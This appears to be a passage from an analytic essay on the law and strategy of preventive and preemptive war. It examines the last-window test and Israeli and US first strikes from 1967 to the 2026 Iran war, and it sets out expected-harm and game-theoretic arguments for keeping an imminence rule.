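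A weapons programme is even weaker evidence of a decision to attack, because governments also build weapons to deter their enemies or bargain with them. If it counts anyway, a single underground programme could satisfy all three conditions without any evidence about an attack. Work on the weapon would show near-term capability, that work combined with hostile speeches would show intent, and moving it underground would show that time to act against it was running out.

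Lubell asks what action in the last window is meant to stop, which could be an attack or the enemy's acquisition of the weapon. Israel told the Security Council on 17 June 2025 that it had acted in "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also wrote of the last feasible opportunity to prevent acquisition. Both statements shift the deadline from the attack to the acquisition of the weapon, although a state can acquire a weapon that it never uses.

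Terry Gill, a Dutch professor of military law, argued in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that dropping the requirement of a reasonably near attack would make self-defence "virtually synonymous with preventive war". This slightly overstates the problem with the test as Schmitt first stated it, because requiring an irrevocable commitment to attack is a real restriction. But Gill's criticism is right if officials can infer that commitment from a weapon and hostile speeches. The only other condition is then that force will be harder to use later, which governments that start preventive wars usually believe.

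Gill would require persuasive evidence that the enemy could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future and had taken concrete steps at least to prepare for one. Orders to military units or a dated operational plan would count, but uranium enrichment would not. Tsagourias rightly answers that governments often cannot publish their intelligence. But if the proof of a decision to attack stays secret, other states cannot tell whether a strike was the last chance to stop that attack or was preventive.

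With Gill's requirement, the last-window test would still be useful against armed groups that are already carrying out attacks and whose next attack has no known date. It would rarely justify bombing a weapons programme years before an attack, because the required evidence seldom exists that early.

The word "last" also restricts governments less than it seems to. After the strikes of February 2026, an analysis on Just Security said Israel appeared to be claiming a "last window of opportunity" again, eight months after its first such claim. Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes at new sites that Israel would be unable to target. If the window counts as closing each time an enemy moves a bombed programme to a deeper site, a government can claim a last chance several times even if the enemy never decides to attack.

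## What happened when states struck first?

Lawyers debating first strikes often discuss five Israeli attacks: on Egypt in 1967, on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, on a Syrian reactor in 2007, and on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. The United States joined the last two. In 1967 Egypt had an army near Israel's border. In the other four cases, the main worry was a nuclear weapon that the target did not yet have. The US invasion of Iraq in 2003 was also a first strike, but the legal case for it rested mainly on Security Council resolutions.

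### Egypt, 1967

In May 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved troops into the Sinai, ordered out the UN peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. At the end of the month he signed a defence pact with Jordan. Israel called up its reserves but could not keep so many workers in uniform for long.

Israel had good evidence of Egypt's capability and some evidence of its intent, but much weaker evidence that Egypt had decided to attack. On 26 May 1967, President Lyndon Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, that American intelligence did not expect an attack and that Israel would win easily if one came. According to the historian Michael Oren, Egypt's military chief had planned an air attack for the next day, but Nasser called it off.

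Early on 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Lawyers later made this attack their standard example of anticipatory self-defence, but Israel did not make that argument at first. It falsely told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved first, and said that Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran had been an act of war.

The Council called for a ceasefire without blaming either side, and Soviet proposals to condemn Israel failed there and in the General Assembly. Those votes are weak evidence of what the law allowed. Some governments may have accepted a right to strike first, but others may have believed Israel's account of the facts, blamed Nasser for the crisis or voted with their Cold War allies.

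Menachem Begin, who had sat in the Israeli cabinet in June 1967, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai "do not prove that Nasser was really about to attack us". The war was preventive if most of his colleagues shared that view at the time, but preemptive if they believed an attack was coming within days, even if they were mistaken. The evidence supports both descriptions, which is a problem for lawyers who treat 1967 as a clear case of preemption.

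Israel's 1967 strike removed any immediate danger from Egypt's air force, but it did not make Egypt give up. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover the land they had lost in the 1967 war. Egypt stopped being a military threat after the peace treaty of 1979, under which Israel returned Sinai.

### The Osirak reactor, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in the 1970s. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had access to the site. Israel believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb and did not trust the inspectors to detect this. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

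Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence. Prime Minister Begin argued that Iraq would fuel the reactor within months, and that bombing it afterwards would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This was an early version of the last-window argument. But the date he gave was for when the reactor would start operating. A finished bomb was still years away, and any decision to use one was even further off.

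On 19 June, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, condemning the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. Echoing Webster, the British ambassador told the Council that there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity" for the attack.

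The United States voted for the resolution but gave two different reasons. The broader one, quoted by former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), was that there was no evidence Iraq was planning an attack, and that a country's capacity to injure or even destroy another does not justify defensive force. But the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council that her government's judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. Only the broader reason rules out preventive war altogether, because Kirkpatrick's leaves room for it once diplomacy has failed.

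Resolution 487 is still the strongest precedent against preventive strikes because the attacker's allies voted for it. It does not settle whether a state may strike first to stop an imminent attack, since most speakers thought no such attack was coming.

The raid's effect on Iraq's weapons programme is disputed. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the American defence secretary Dick Cheney thanked the Israelis for making that war easier to fight. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid. She drew on Iraqi documents and interviews with scientists from the programme. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a weapons programme in secret. His scientists had to enrich uranium, a slower and more difficult route, but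 a decade later they were close to being able to build a bomb.

Her evidence undermines the common belief that one raid ended Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The 1991 war and the intrusive inspections that followed did far more to stop the programme. But her evidence does not prove that the raid was a mistake, because without the raid Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway, with a working reactor to help him.

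### The Syrian reactor, 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israel obtained photographs of a building in the Syrian desert that looked like a North Korean reactor. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined because American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. Israel bombed the building on 6 September.

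Israel made no legal claim about its bombing of a building in Syria and did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Syria insisted that the building had been an ordinary military site, since otherwise it would have had to admit hiding a reactor from the IAEA. Few governments apart from North Korea condemned the bombing. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

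The silence is weak evidence of customary law, because neither Israel nor Syria made a legal argument for other governments to accept or reject. Some lawyers read it as a sign that governments had softened their position since Resolution 487, but it may only show that they were glad the reactor was gone and saw no reason to defend a country that denied having one.

Syria is the best case for the effectiveness of a preventive strike. Israel hit a single known building, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt the reactor. Islamic State later occupied much of the surrounding province, which makes many people more grateful for the raid. But the civil war that began in 2011 would probably have crippled a Syrian weapons programme even without the raid.

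### Iran, June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was much larger and more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's. By June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Bombs usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. If enriched further, the stock would have been enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA measure. Yet in March 2025 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon.

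On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and they never went.

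Israel's legal arguments were that it had a last window of opportunity to act and that it was already at war with Iran, which had fired missiles and drones at it twice in 2024 and had been substantially involved in the attacks by Hamas and other armed groups since October 2023. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June and told the Security Council five days later that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel.

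Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen accepted only the second of Israel's arguments. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they write that they did not think an Iranian attack was imminent, but saw the strikes as part of Israel's defence in a war that Iran had joined through its proxies. This claim is much more conventional than the last-window test because it starts with an attack that has already happened. It depends on how closely Iran was involved in its proxies' attacks, since under the Nicaragua judgment merely arming a group is not enough.

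The fighting ended with a ceasefire on 24 June. Several Western governments backed Israel, while the BRICS group condemned the strikes.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants known to be operating, and President Trump said it had "completely and totally obliterated" the nuclear threat. But it also ended the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on terms for inspectors to return, but in November Iran declared the agreement void. This chronology comes from the IAEA's report, which Tabnak published in Persian as *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026).

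### Iran, February 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start. American and Iranian negotiators had been meeting that month, and the Omani mediators said technical talks were due the following week. According to Shany and Cohen, the 2025 war had set back Iran's nuclear programme, making the nuclear threat less imminent. Even Michael Schmitt, who had found a plausible case for Israel in 2025, wrote with two colleagues before the new attack that no similar justification existed.

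American officials gave several reasons for the war, which do not fit together well.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Claim | Depends on an imminent attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Mike Waltz, UN ambassador | Iran's hostility and terrorism over 47 years were a series of armed attacks | No |
| 2 March | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Iran would hit American forces as soon as Israel attacked it | Yes |
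| Early March | President Trump | Iran was going to attack first | Yes |
| 10 March | Letter to the Security Council | The US was defending Israel and itself | Unclear |
| 21 April | Reed Rubinstein, legal adviser | The strikes continued an existing conflict | No |

Rubio made the most unusual claim. He told reporters on 2 March that the United States had struck first to reduce its losses, because the government knew that Israel was likely to attack and that Iran would then "immediately come after us". This reason describes an attack expected within days. On the same day, he also gave a reason that describes a preventive war, saying the operation was needed because in a year or 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it.

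The law scholar Eliav Lieblich called the first argument double preemption in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). In ordinary preemption, a government has to predict what one adversary will do. Here the United States had to predict that Israel would attack and could not be dissuaded, and then that Iran would respond by attacking Americans. If each prediction had an 80 per cent chance of being right (an invented figure), the chance that both were right would be 64 per cent.

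Lieblich accepts that such a claim might work in theory for a genuine bystander. Suppose two countries are about to fight, and one has threatened to bomb an uninvolved third country. The third country has done nothing to deserve the attack, so it may have some right to prevent it, although it might have to direct its force at whichever country is starting the war unlawfully.

But the United States had planned the attack with Israel for months and supplied the intelligence used to kill Khamenei. Lieblich argues that a government cannot defend itself in advance against the response to an attack that it is helping to carry out. It must first stop helping and use whatever influence it has to stop its partner. The United States is Israel's main supplier of weapons and could at least have tried to stop it. This objection is decisive, because if Rubio's argument were sound, any two allies could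 create a right of self-defence for themselves by planning an attack that their target was bound to answer.

Trump contradicted Rubio within hours, and Rubio soon retreated from the claim. The White House report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

In its letter of 10 March, the government told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence at Israel's request and also in its own self-defence. It added that any judgement about imminence should take account of Iran's conduct over decades and the danger of Iran having nuclear weapons. Finucane (2026) replied in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the government had identified no legal basis for the attack in its letter. He called it a war of choice because, he argued, nothing had made force necessary at the end of February.

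### The argument from an existing conflict

Rubinstein, the U.S. State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest American justification seven weeks into the war, in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). (Epic Fury was the American name for the operation.) He argued that the United States, Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since June 2025 at the latest, and probably for years before that, so the attack of 28 February was another round of the same war.

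If that is right, the government does not have to show that an Iranian attack was about to happen. A state may first use force in self-defence only if an armed attack has occurred or is imminent. Once a war is under way, nobody expects the defender to prove before each air raid that the enemy is about to strike again. Rubinstein treated the American case as part of a war already under way. He wrote that the United States did not rely on a theory of imminence and did not even have to reassess necessity and proportionality while the conflict lasted.

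His argument requires that the first use of force was lawful and that the conflict had not ended before February. He supported the second claim by pointing out that the June 2025 ceasefire was meant to allow negotiations, that nobody had signed a peace agreement, and that all three governments had kept planning for more fighting. He quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds that an international armed conflict ends only when hostilities have stopped with some stability and are unlikely to resume.

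Finucane answered that Rubinstein had confused two bodies of law. The Red Cross test determines when soldiers must obey the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners and civilians. That protection should begin early and end late, so the threshold for a conflict is very low, and the capture of a single soldier can count as the start of one. It would be strange if the same low threshold gave a government a continuing right to bomb another country. Finucane gave the example of Ukraine, where Russia had occupied Crimea in 2014 and was still fighting in the east through its proxies in February 2022, but nobody thinks this made its full invasion lawful.

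Rubinstein also cited a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, but it supports less than he claimed. Egan had said that a state that had lawfully used force against an armed group need not reassess whether an attack is imminent before each later action against that group, as long as hostilities had not ended. He did not extend this to other states, or to the requirements of necessity and proportionality. According to a government document from the same year, those two requirements still apply during a conflict when force affects the rights of other states.

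The administration's own statements were another problem. In June 2025, Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war with Iran. In October, the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended.

Even if the conflict had continued, Rubinstein still had to show that it began with an armed attack. He listed attacks by Iran and its proxies since the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, along with Iran's missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024. Finucane objected that Israel had bombed an Iranian government building in Damascus before the first missile attack and had killed a Hamas official in Tehran before the second. He also thought most of the attacks on Americans needed more evidence connecting them to Iran. Rubinstein named no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the ceasefire and 28 February.

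Rubinstein said he did not need the last-window argument, but he included it in a footnote as a fallback. He wrote that the last effective chance to protect people from a nuclear attack by a regime like Iran's would come before it obtained the weapon. This again treats acquiring a weapon as if it were the attack.

### What the defenders say

In *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (March 2026), Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer who teaches at Duke University, argued first that the United States was already at war with Iran. He cited the law professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who argued in the Washington Post that Iran's attacks over several years had triggered a right of self-defence, and that this right lasts until Iran loses the will or the capacity to continue attacking.

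The argument has a real basis, because a government that faces a hundred small attacks by the same enemy should not have to treat each one as a separate incident. If it had to, the attacker could avoid any serious response by keeping each attack small. Dunlap points to the doctrine of accumulation of events, under which a series of lesser uses of force can together amount to an armed attack. According to the Belgian scholar Tom Ruys, states that have relied on the doctrine include the United States, Russia, China and Iran.

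But Corn and Kittrie let the right of self-defence last too long. If it continues until the enemy can no longer attack, a state that has been attacked once may bomb that enemy's factories for decades. It would have a permanent right of preventive war against any past attacker. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice rejected a claim of self-defence for force that began months after an offensive had ended.

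Dunlap's second justification was that Iran posed an imminent threat, because imminence now depends on the scale of a possible attack and the chance of stopping it later. He noted that he had considered the same question thirteen years earlier and found the evidence against Iran insufficient. To show that the law had changed, he cited American government statements and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which most of a group of experts on cyber operations rejected a test based only on timing. Those experts wrote in their own names, so their view is evidence of specialist opinion but does not change what states have accepted.

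He also argued that Iran's air defences were unusually weak after the 2025 war and might soon recover, so an attack in February would be safer for pilots and more precise. That was a good military reason for choosing the date, but weak air defences do not make an Iranian attack more imminent, and they usually make an enemy less dangerous.

The third justification was the Iranian government's killing of thousands of protesters in January 2026. Dunlap conceded that the responsibility to protect foreign populations had never become a legal basis for using force without the Security Council's approval. This justification is unrelated to self-defence, and American officials did not base their legal case on it.

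Kenneth Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior military lawyer, defended a more careful version of the continuing-conflict argument in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He agreed that the conflict had never ended, since a ceasefire only pauses a war, and that lawyers were wrong to ask whether each attack was imminent. But he would apply necessity and proportionality throughout a war, judging them against the defender's overall aims. He admitted that the American case was most open to challenge on these tests, because the government kept changing its reasons. He also asked what had changed between June 2025, when the programme was described as "obliterated", and the attack eight months later.

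His version is the best defence of the 2026 war because it does not let a government avoid the law by citing an old conflict. For the same reason, it probably does not justify the war. The two sides had observed a ceasefire for eight months, the programme was weaker than before and the next round of talks was days away.

### Why many governments were milder than the lawyers

Most international lawyers thought the 2026 attack on Iran was illegal, but many governments declined to say so. Shany and Cohen found that Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania supported the attack. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand took no position on its legality but supported the attackers' political aims. Spain was the first EU member to oppose the attack strongly, and Italy later joined Spain in rejecting its legality. France criticised the attack but blamed Iran for the wider escalation. China and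 Russia condemned the attack, while the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect, and that this was not the time to lecture allies. Maxime Prévot, Belgium's foreign minister, acknowledged that the operation did not comply with the law but called it "justified for global security".

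Shany and Cohen suggest two explanations besides loyalty to the United States. Governments may have judged the war illegal but legitimate, as many did when NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, or they may be returning to the nineteenth-century idea of self-preservation. Shany and Cohen think either would be dangerous, because each government would decide for itself when morality or survival excused using force. They blame the Security Council for failing to deal with Iran earlier.

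Two other law professors, Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton, replied that there is no general dissatisfaction with the Charter's rules on force. They pointed out that if the attackers had expected broad support, they could have asked the General Assembly for it.

The mild reactions therefore provide little evidence that the law has changed. A government that declines to discuss the law has not said it believes the law permits the attack. Prévot's statement is evidence against a new right, because he supported the war while admitting that it broke the existing rule. Canada's early support also became harder to interpret when Prime Minister Mark Carney later called the attack inconsistent with international law.

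But the reactions do show that breaking the rule now draws less condemnation. In 1981 the United States voted to condemn an ally for bombing a reactor. In 2026 several governments with a reputation for supporting international law would not say whether it applied. If this continues, the rule could still be taught and cited but no longer affect what governments do.

### What became of Iran's nuclear programme

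The war has not produced a settlement. The sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported from a draft that Iran would have to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions but not permanently end them. The agreement soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. By 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), the US navy was blockading Iranian ports, tankers were hitting mines in the strait, and the two governments had been deadlocked for months.

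Inspectors know less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before the first bombing. In June 2026, three months after the second war began, a confidential IAEA report recorded no major change in the agency's overall assessment, according to Shafaq News, which cited Reuters. On 9 September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China, which can veto any measure, had voted against the referral.

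When the IAEA issued its next report, on 13 November, its inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. Nobody outside the country can check whether it has. The agency's inspectors had planned to visit the Isfahan plant on the morning of the first attack, but the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

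The 440.9 kilograms of uranium are also unaccounted for. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, enough by its own measure for at least four weapons if enriched further. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran blames the attackers for the situation.

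The strikes therefore made it much harder for Iran to enrich uranium, but also much harder for anyone to know what it was doing with the uranium it already had. In late November, Trump said that if the United States took any further step, it would certainly hit a site known as Pickaxe Mountain, although it had seen no real activity there, according to Sky News Arabia's *Araghchi: Iran's Proposal to Open the Strait of Hormuz Is Still on the Table* (2026). Around the same time, Israel's defence minister accused Iran of developing chemical weapons but did not say where or how far the work had got. Without inspectors, both governments' suspicions are hard to confirm or refute, which matters for any decision to strike again.

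### How common are such strikes, and do they work?

Preemptive wars are rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found that three, about 4 per cent, broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the war of 1967. He found that the attackers in those three also had other motives.

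Reiter argued that governments hold back partly because striking first is politically damaging. In October 1973, for example, Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir had reliable warning on the morning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack, but she refused her chief of staff's request for a preemptive air strike, largely because she feared losing American support. The attack was much more clearly imminent than in 1967, when Israel did strike first.

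Reiter's count depends on judgements about motive, and historians still argue about all three wars. It also covers only wars, so it leaves out single raids like the one on Osirak and crises in which a threat of preemption worked without fighting. But even if he missed several cases, states have seldom gone to war to forestall an imminent attack, the kind most lawyers would let them forestall. Governments that strike first are usually worried about a more distant threat.

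*Attacking the Atom* (2011), by Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, compares the effects of attacks on nuclear facilities from the Second World War onward. Some delayed the target's programme, while others achieved little. Many took place during existing wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, so they are imperfect guides to a peacetime raid. A country already at war can bomb the same site repeatedly and does not have to worry about starting a conflict.

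A delay is still useful, since a government may fall or change its mind in the meantime, but it has to be weighed against the strike's other effects. Iraq's secret programme after 1981 and Iran's exclusion of inspectors after 2025 suggest that a strike can make a rival more determined and harder to monitor. Syria is the counterexample, but it had only one reactor and little ability to build another by itself.

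The five cases are weak evidence of custom. Israel struck first in each of them, so they reveal little about what states in general believe they may do. It claimed that Egypt had attacked in 1967, invoked anticipatory self-defence in 1981 and offered no legal justification in 2007. In 2025 it argued both that it had a last window to act and that it was already in a continuing war. The American government relied on the continuing-war argument in 2026. The Security Council judged only the 1981 attack, which it condemned unanimously. A government that wanted to prove a customary right of preventive self-defence would have to explain why the attackers so often did not rely on that right.

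The cases are also weak evidence of whether preventive strikes leave the attacker better off. Nobody knows whether Nasser would have attacked, whether Saddam would have built a bomb sooner without the raid, or whether Iran would ever have built one. Israel also chose targets that it expected to beat and that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its results would be a poor guide for a state considering a strike on a nuclear-armed rival.

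## Why keep a fixed rule instead of weighing the expected harm?

A government that fears an attack in the distant future could estimate the expected harm to itself from striking and from waiting, multiplying the probability of each harm by its size, and choose the option with the lower total. This approach sets no limit on how far in the future the attack may be. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Posner and Sykes (2005) modelled states deciding whether to use force against rogue states and argued that under certain conditions the law might properly let a state defend itself before a threat is imminent.

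Richard Posner, an American judge and the father of Eric Posner, had published a numerical version of the idea, which Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) quotes. In his example, an enemy that is building up its forces has a 50 per cent chance of attacking later, and the attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected loss is 50. Spending another 15 on defence would reduce the expected loss to 20, for a total cost of 35. A preventive strike today would cost only 5 and eliminate the danger. Posner concluded that the strike was justified, and gave Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936 as an example.

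His arithmetic is correct, but he assumed that the strike would do almost no harm and could not fail. With his other numbers unchanged, a strike would be a mistake if its harm exceeded 35. British leaders in 1936 did not expect an easy and final victory. In *Preventive War*, Levy summarises Scott Silverstone's argument that these leaders feared military action would leave their security problems unsolved and contribute to an unstable postwar order.

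Some people want leaders to weigh the risks without numbers. In an article on Iran, Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush, argued that a president must decide whether a threat is grave enough for war and whether anything short of war would make the risk acceptable. He called this judgement "inherently political" and thought intelligence analysts should stay out of it. But if a president gives no estimate of the risk, nobody can check the judgement afterwards.

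### Why a weakening state may want to fight early

Even a state that only wants security may attack because it fears its opponent is growing too powerful, as the economists Baliga and Sjostrom note in a survey of models of war. In James Fearon's 1995 model of a declining state, this can happen between two rational governments.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today the first state has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war. In five years its rival will have a bigger army, and the first state's chance will have fallen to 30 per cent. The rival could then expect 60 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave the first state at most 40. Leaving aside what it earns from the territory in the meantime, the first state does better by fighting now.

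Both governments would prefer a deal based on today's balance of power, since it would spare them the losses of a war. The rival could promise not to ask for more when it is stronger, but it will then have good reason to break that promise, and nobody can force it to comply. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In this simple version, the declining state is tempted to fight whenever the expected shift in power (here 40) exceeds the two states' combined losses from a war (here 20).

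The declining state fights to keep territory, not to stop an attack. A legal right to choose the smaller loss would still cover it unless the law limited which losses count. In an article also called *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) proposes counting only the threat of an armed attack on a people's basic rights, not a threat to their prosperity. Japan depended on imported raw materials in 1941, and the US navy could have cut them off. If economic threats counted, Luban argues, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor would have been justified.

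### A worked example

The case for weighing is stronger when the government really fears an attack. Suppose it puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent and the harm from one at 1,000 units. A strike now would do 40 units of harm and have a 70 per cent chance of removing the threat. The expected harm from striking is therefore 40 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 70. If the government waits and has no chance of being warned, the expected harm is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so on these invented figures it should strike.

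But if an attack is coming, a government that waits may learn of it in time, with probability *w*. Defending after a warning, which could mean a preemptive strike on forces about to attack, stops the attack at a loss of 60. The expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (60*w* + 1,000(1 − *w*)). When *w* is about 0.32, this equals the loss from striking without waiting. When *w* is 0.9, the expected loss from waiting is only 15.4.

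| Chance of attack | Cost of attack | Chance of warning | Expected loss from striking | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | None | 70 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 32% | 70 | about 70 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90% | 70 | 15.4 |
| 2% | 1,000 | None | 46 | 20 |
| 2% | 100,000 | 10% | 640 | about 1,800 |

The results depend partly on what happens after a failed strike. The example assumes that the government then gets no warning of the attack. If a warning were as likely as before, striking would look better, and the break-even value of *w* would rise to about 0.46. But a failed strike may provoke the enemy. If it doubled the chance of an attack to 20 per cent, the expected loss from striking would be 100, the same as from waiting with no warning. Silverstone argues in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War* that preventive wars usually create the greater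 danger they were meant to avoid.

An honest mistake about the probability of an attack can also reverse the decision. If the true chance is 2 per cent, waiting is better even with no warning, because the expected loss is 20 from waiting and 46 from striking. A government that believed its own estimate of 10 per cent would start a war it should have avoided. With no warning, striking becomes the better choice above about 5.7 per cent, and few intelligence analysts could reliably tell a 4 per cent chance of war from an 8 per cent chance.

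When a warning is likely, the estimated chance of an attack matters much less. With a 90 per cent chance of warning, waiting would still be better if the true chance of an attack were 30 per cent. Imminence therefore works as a rule of thumb where governments forecast badly but can expect to see an attack coming, because they can make the right choice without knowing the probability.

Governments forecast badly, especially about distant threats. In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Shue (2005) points out that even visible preparations can mislead. In October 1973 Henry Kissinger raised the alert level of American nuclear forces only to warn the Soviet Union to stay out of a conflict, but Soviet leaders could have mistaken the alert for the start of an attack. Luban adds that when a threat is distant, even the rival's own leaders may not know what they will want in a few years.

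Shue accepts preemption in rare cases, but only if the evidence is compelling and waiting would be extremely damaging. If a state's defence would probably succeed anyway, he thinks it should wait for the attack.

The rule fails in the last row of the table, where the harm is vast and a warning is unlikely. Waiting there leads to almost three times as much expected harm as striking, even though the chance of an attack is only 2 per cent. This was the strongest part of the American strategy of 2002. But weighing also becomes unreliable in this case. With these figures, it favours a strike whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 1,500, and no intelligence agency can tell that from 1 in 15,000. In Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), the transcript of a debate, the law professor Harold Koh recalls Ron Suskind's account of the Bush administration treating a 1 per cent chance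 as a certainty. A government that reasoned this way could justify striking on almost any suspicion.

The example also ignores everyone outside the striking state. If the strike caused a loss of 50 in the other country, the total for striking would be 120, and waiting would be better in the first row too. PRIO's *Preventive war is wrong* draws on the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius to argue that it is unjust to punish a person or a state for a wrong they might commit later. A government could reply that it is protecting itself, not punishing anyone. But if the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, nine out of ten such strikes would kill people whose country was not going to attack.

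### Why rivals need a rule

A government deciding whether to strike must also consider that its rival may be making the same calculation and may act first. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, raised this objection to cost-benefit arguments for preventive war.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

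A right to strike early can give a state a reason to attack that it would not otherwise have. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first and 50 if it struck first itself. It believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is determined to attack. Waiting has an expected loss of 20, so the state waits. Now suppose both states claim a right to strike early, and the state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that even a peaceful rival would attack out of fear. The total chance of an attack rises to 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 per cent, and the expected loss from waiting rises to 60. The state now does better by striking, although neither side has become more hostile.

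Shue explains how a rule against striking first can reverse this process. If most states follow the rule most of the time, each has less reason to fear an attack, and so less reason to attack out of fear. He does not claim that the rule makes anyone entirely safe, since some states will break it and it does nothing about other motives for war, such as hatred.

This kind of fear alone may seldom be enough to start a war. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the costs of fighting, which fits Dan Reiter's finding that very few wars began this way. But even an advantage smaller than those costs narrows the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, so it can contribute to wars that start for other reasons.

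Luban argues that a right to preventive war must be judged as a rule open to every state, by asking what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He therefore rejects a general right to strike whenever fighting early looks better than waiting. During the Cold War, such a right could have justified a Soviet first strike on the United States, or an American one on the Soviet Union. It could also justify strikes between states such as North Korea and Japan, or Ethiopia and Eritrea.

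Luban objects that a right to preventive war would allow too many wars, particularly where people's judgment is worst. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats and seldom think clearly when the stakes are very high. The right would also make rivals threats to each other, as Schelling's argument suggests, and let each attack the other for that reason. Dishonest governments could also exaggerate a threat, but Luban gives this less weight because his other objections apply even when governments act in good faith.

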